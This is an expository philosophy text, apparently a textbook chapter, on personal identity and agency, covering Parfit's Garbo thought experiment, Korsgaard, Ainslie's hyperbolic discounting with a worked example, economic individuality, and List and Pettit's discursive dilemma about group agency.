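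People disagree more about the rules of choice than about the rules of addition, so mistakes in choice are harder to identify. Someone who makes the Allais choices may have made a mistake, like the damaged calculator, or may be correctly following a rule that gives extra weight to certainty. Her choices are the same in both cases. A psychologist could describe how and why Savage changed his mind about these choices. To find out whether he was right to change his mind, the psychologist would have to look at his hundred tickets and ask what she herself had reason to choose.

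## Whether a person is one discrete agent

When Ana asks what she has reason to choose, she assumes that she is a single agent and that the person who decides tonight will still exist to enjoy the concert. Rational-agent models include the same assumptions, because they give each player a fixed boundary and a single set of preferences. Ross, who holds that a change of tastes creates a new agent, avoids these assumptions only by denying that economic agents are people.

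### A person who turns into Greta Garbo

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asks what makes someone the same person from one year to the next, even if their character changes. In his example, a white billiard ball painted red is still the same ball, and people can likewise change a great deal without being replaced by someone else. One traditional answer is that each of us has a soul, which stays the same whatever happens to our memories and bodies. Parfit, a *reductionist* about persons, thinks that being the same person over time just consists in the continuity of a brain and body, and in psychological relations such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention.

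These relations come in degrees. Ana will remember far less of tonight at seventy than she will tomorrow morning, though a chain of overlapping memories will still connect her to it. Parfit calls the direct links *connectedness* and the overlapping chains *continuity*.

If identity consists in relations of this kind, there should be cases in which it is neither true nor false that someone has survived. Parfit imagines a series of possible operations on himself. In the first, the surgeons do nothing. In the second, they replace a few of his cells with ones modelled on those of the film star Greta Garbo at thirty. He loses a few memories, seems to remember a little of Garbo's life, and now enjoys acting. Each operation goes slightly further than the one before. Near the end, the person who wakes up is like Garbo in almost every way but still has a few of Parfit's habits. In the last operation,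 the surgeons destroy his brain and body and build a perfect copy of Garbo out of new matter.

Parfit clearly survives the first operation and clearly doesn't survive the last. If survival is all or nothing, then somewhere in between are two operations that differ by only a few cells and perhaps one memory, and he would survive one but not the other. Nobody could ever find out which two. Asking the patient wouldn't help, because believing that you are Parfit doesn't make you Parfit. Parfit finds it easier to accept that "Will it be me?" is an empty question in the middle of the series. We could know exactly which cells and memories remained, and there would be nothing else to find out. Most of us already think this way about heaps. If someone asks whether nine grains of sand are a heap, we can decide to use the word only for ten or more, but we wouldn't learn anything new about the sand by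 doing so.

Parfit admits that this is hard to believe if the person who wakes up will be in agony, since it seems that he must either feel the pain or not. A soul that was either wholly present or wholly absent would guarantee an answer. He allows that we could have had evidence for souls if brain injuries had always either left a person's memory and character intact or replaced them completely, but in fact they do many kinds of partial damage.

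Some philosophers, notably Timothy Williamson, hold that even the word "heap" has a sharp boundary that we can't know. If they are right, the name "Parfit" could have one too, and the series of operations doesn't prove otherwise. But it would still be hard to see why a boundary that depended on a few cells should matter, and Parfit needs little more than that for his conclusions about ethics.

### Future selves and other people

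Parfit concludes that connectedness and continuity are what matter in survival, not identity itself. This conflicts with the common view that a rational person cares equally about every part of her future. Ana is much more closely connected to herself tomorrow than to herself in forty years. Parfit argues that she can therefore rationally care less about a day of pain in forty years than about one tomorrow, though not simply because it is further away. He answers the objection that all the parts of her future are equally hers by comparing them to relatives. The birds outside his window share an ancestor with him, so in one sense they are as much his relatives as his children are, but they can't claim an equal share of his estate.

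So a boy who takes up smoking, knowing it may give him a painful death in fifty years, might not be irrational. Parfit still criticises him, suggesting that the boy is acting immorally because he is doing to his older self what it would be wrong to do to another person.

Parfit's other conclusion concerns fairness. Most of us think that Ana may accept a painful hour at the dentist to save herself two painful hours next year, but that nobody may impose the painful hour on Ben to save Ana the two. John Rawls complained that utilitarians, who add up everyone's gains and losses, ignore this difference between persons. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) suggested that reductionism could affect moral principles such as fair distribution in two ways. Fair distribution might matter less if the unity of a person is a less deep fact than we thought, and it might apply between Ana's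 youth and her old age, as well as between Ana and Ben, if that unity also holds in degrees. By 1984 Parfit thought it more plausible to care more about how much suffering there is and less about who suffers.

*Should Ethics Be Impersonal* (Adams, 1989) strongly disagrees with this move towards a more impersonal ethics. The dentist example gives some reason to agree with Adams, since Ben gets nothing in return for his painful hour, however loosely Ana is connected to herself next year. *Disintegrated persons and distributive principles* (Shoemaker, 2002) adds that connectedness can hold to some degree between different people. Ana may share more of her plans with Ben than with herself at eighty. So connectedness alone can't show where one person ends and the next begins.

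### One body and one life to lead

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Korsgaard grants for the sake of argument that Parfit is right about the metaphysics, but she thinks Ana still has reason to regard herself as one agent, because she has to act.

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the nerves that connect the two halves of the brain. After such an operation, one man reached to hug his wife with one arm and pushed her away with the other. If the halves of Ana's brain produced conflicting movements like these and neither half prevailed, she would get nothing done. Because she has only one body to act with, conflicts among her motives have to be resolved somehow. Deliberation also requires unity. When Ana chooses between two desires, she thinks of herself as someone over and above them who can have reasons to act on one rather than the other, instead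 of just waiting to see which is stronger. She need not be a separate thing, such as a soul, to think of herself this way.

Korsgaard then extends the argument to unity over time. Nobody can have a career or a friendship in a single moment, and Ana can't sensibly book a concert ticket without counting on someone to use it. Korsgaard writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," which reverses the usual assumption that Ana leads one life because she is one person.

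Parfit compares a person to a nation, whose existence involves nothing more than its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. Korsgaard thinks a state is a better comparison. A group with a shared history becomes a state when it adopts a way of settling disputes and making decisions. For practical purposes, people have to treat a state's identity as more definite than a nation's, even though forming a state adds no mysterious extra entity.

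On this account, Ana has to achieve unity, and she can partly fail, as states do. The account also does not imply that she has a single utility function. She can carry out a plan without a complete ranking of her options, just as a government can follow one foreign policy while its ministers disagree about nearly everything.

The argument from deliberation seems stronger than the argument from the body. The American twins Abby and Brittany Hensel share one pair of arms and one pair of legs, and each controls one side. They have to cooperate to walk or drive a car, and they do so very well. But nobody thinks this makes them one person, because each decides from her own point of view. Korsgaard could say that they become a single agent for the purpose of driving. She accepts that there are "agents of different sizes", and that a human body is the basic unit only as things stand. But then the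 need to act together can't be what makes someone one person rather than two.

In Parfit's operations, the surgeons impose every change from outside. If Ana had instead spent thirty years making herself more like Garbo, she might end up just as different from the person she is now, but she would have made the changes herself. This difference matters to Korsgaard because of her emphasis on agency. She thinks a person can remain continuous with her earlier self through even drastic changes of character if she is the author of those changes.

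### A bargain between Monday and Friday

The American psychiatrist George Ainslie has argued since the 1970s that the agreement Korsgaard describes is hard to reach, because our preferences shift as a reward gets closer. In his theory, the present value of a reward is roughly

A/(1 + kD),

where A is its value when it arrives, D is the delay and k measures the person's impatience. This is *hyperbolic discounting*. People and other animals both seem to discount in this way.

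Suppose Ana plays in an orchestra that rehearses every Saturday evening, and her friends give a late party every Friday. The party is worth 60 to her at the time and playing well at the rehearsal is worth 100, but a late night ruins her playing. D is measured in days, and k is 1.

| | Party | Rehearsal | Ana prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Monday | 60/5 = 12 | 100/6 ≈ 16.7 | the rehearsal |
| On Friday evening | 60/1 = 60 | 100/2 = 50 | the party |

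Suppose a woman plans all week to stay at home, then decides half a day before a party to go, though she has learned nothing new about either option. On Monday she would pay a friend to give her party ticket away, and on Friday she would pay to get it back. Someone could therefore use her as a money pump, taking her money both times and leaving her with the ticket she started with.

Economists traditionally assume *exponential* discounting, in which each day of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the same fraction. This can make Ana just as impatient without making her inconsistent. If the fraction is a half, she values the party over the rehearsal by a ratio of 6 to 5 on both Monday and Friday evening.

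According to *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, in its review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will* (2001), he regards the will as a bargaining situation. Interests that belong to different times compete for control and partly cooperate. On Friday evening, Ana's interest in this week's rehearsal is too weak to win alone, but it can combine with her interest in later ones. Suppose she believes that whatever she does tonight, she will do again on the next six Fridays. The seven parties are now worth

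60 × (1 + 1/8 + 1/15 + … + 1/43) ≈ 79.4,

and the seven rehearsals are worth

100 × (1/2 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … + 1/44) ≈ 80.0,

so she stays at home. With only six Fridays at stake she would go to the party. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the players are the same person at different times. A rule such as "never go out before a rehearsal" works for as long as Ana expects to keep it, and one exception may be enough to end that expectation.

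The reversal shows that Ana has no single ranking that lasts all week, but it less clearly shows that there are several agents inside her. Everything Ana knew on Monday is still available to the interest that wins on Friday, which uses the same memory and the same hands as Monday's interest. One formula with one value of k describes both interests. An economist could therefore describe Ana as one agent with changing preferences and predict the same reversal, but would still need something like Ainslie's bargain to explain why her rule works.

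### Economists and the individual

The economist John Davis thinks his colleagues have spent decades revising their idea of rationality without revising the accompanying idea of the individual. In *Bounded Rationality and Bounded Individuality* (2014), he points out that in standard theory the individual *is* a utility function. One can attribute such a function to a firm, a nation, an animal or an algorithm, so the theory is not specific to human beings. The theory also has no individual to describe when someone's choices are inconsistent, and Davis says that such a person risks being "money-pumped out of existence".

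He takes two limits on individuality from two schools of behavioural economics. The first comes from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Someone who expected a bonus of €2,000 may therefore experience €1,000 as a loss. When the reference point moves, a person's order of preference can change, and over time the theory's individual may break up into several selves. The second limit comes from Herbert Simon, who introduced bounded rationality and thought that our surroundings shape our preferences themselves. If so, part of the explanation of what Ana does lies outside her, and she is a less independent cause of events than economists assume.

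Utility functions are poor stand-ins for people, because Ana and Ben had the same utilities for their three possible evenings and were still two people. But the same example also counts against the idea that one person is several selves. If two people can share one utility function, one person can presumably have two, and Ana doesn't become two people between Monday and Friday. Davis's second limit is more important because it applies even to someone whose preferences are perfectly consistent.

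### A committee with a view of its own

Christian List and Philip Pettit's best-known argument that some groups are agents begins with a puzzle about majority voting. Suppose an orchestra's committee has to decide whether to offer Ana a permanent place. Its three members agree that they should if and only if she plays well enough and the orchestra can afford her.

| | Does she play well enough? | Can we afford her? | Should we offer her the place? |
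|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emil | Yes | No | No |
| Farid | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict the rule that everyone accepts. The committee could vote only on the first two questions and apply the rule to the results. It would then offer Ana the place, although two of its three members think it should not. Or it could vote only on the last question and turn her down, although most members think she plays well enough and most think the orchestra can afford her.

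List and Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. No procedure can guarantee the group complete and consistent judgements on connected questions like these if it must work whatever consistent views the members hold, count every member equally, and settle each question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question.

A committee that has to defend its decisions next year will sometimes need to hold a view that most of its members reject. List and Pettit conclude that a group's views are not simply the majority's views on each question, although they still supervene on the members' attitudes and how the group is organised. This is a good reason to treat the committee as an agent when we explain or predict its decisions. It might be a clear case of an agent by Dennett's standard, since someone who knew its earlier rulings could often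 predict the next one better than someone who knew only the members' opinions. But the argument gives us no reason to think that the committee can suffer, or that dissolving it would wrong anyone apart from the people it affects.

If agents can have other agents as parts, agency may be less definite than it seems. SJ Beard argued in a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong that agency is not a *natural kind*, a category that reflects how the world is rather than our own interests. In the comments, Beard traced the idea to Parfit and wrote that calling something an agent summarises other facts about how it makes decisions and acts on them, and that a summary that works for people may mislead us about AI systems. One commenter replied that agency is as natural a kind as many concepts in biology if the standard is less demanding, and that the essay had concentrated on the von Neumann–Morgenstern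 axioms, which are not central to agency. Beard conceded that this emphasis might be misplaced. Another commenter thought that evolution makes agency a natural concept for creatures that sense and move, even if most of them follow a loose bundle of habits rather than a utility function. The researcher Jan Kulveit wants a mathematical theory of agents made of other agents. In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he says that social choice theory, which studies voting and similar procedures, describes how members determine a group's decision but can't easily express how a group changes its members, as when a cult wants its followers to be more devoted.

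### When it is safe to count people

A hiker can count the mountains on an island without knowing exactly where each one begins, as long as no two peaks are so close that she can't tell whether they are one mountain or two. People are usually easier to count. Nobody at a polling station is near the middle of Parfit's series of operations, and each voter can make up her own mind. Parfit, Korsgaard and someone who believed in souls would all count the same number of voters. A game theorist can just as safely count Ana and Ben as two players in a single game.

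Counting people as *equal* units requires more than this. As Parfit's remark about the birds suggests, "we are all equally persons" might be true in a sense too superficial to support equal treatment. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls points out that all the points inside a circle are equally inside it, though some are nearer the edge. Similarly, if a certain level of capacity for living by a plan and for a sense of justice is enough for equal standing, having more of that capacity gives nobody a higher standing. This shows that equality is compatible with differences of degree, but not why this capacity is the one that matters. Anyone who believes in the equal worth of persons, as Franklin does, has to defend that belief on other grounds. But the belief doesn't depend on persons having sharp boundaries, so Parfit's operations don't refute it.

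Borderline cases are harder. In his 1973 paper, Parfit suggested that embryos might become people only by degrees. If so, it would be inaccurate to count an embryo as either one person or none. Counting both people and companies also causes problems. Even if List and Pettit are right that companies are agents, a city that gave one vote to every resident and one to every company would count some owners' interests twice.

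Correctly counting the agents in a person may not settle the important question of which preference to follow when the person's preferences conflict over time. Suppose a woman signs a document refusing treatment if she develops severe dementia. Ten years later she has the disease, seems contented, and catches pneumonia. Her doctors can be certain that they have one patient and still not know whether to follow the preference she had when she signed or the one she seems to have now.
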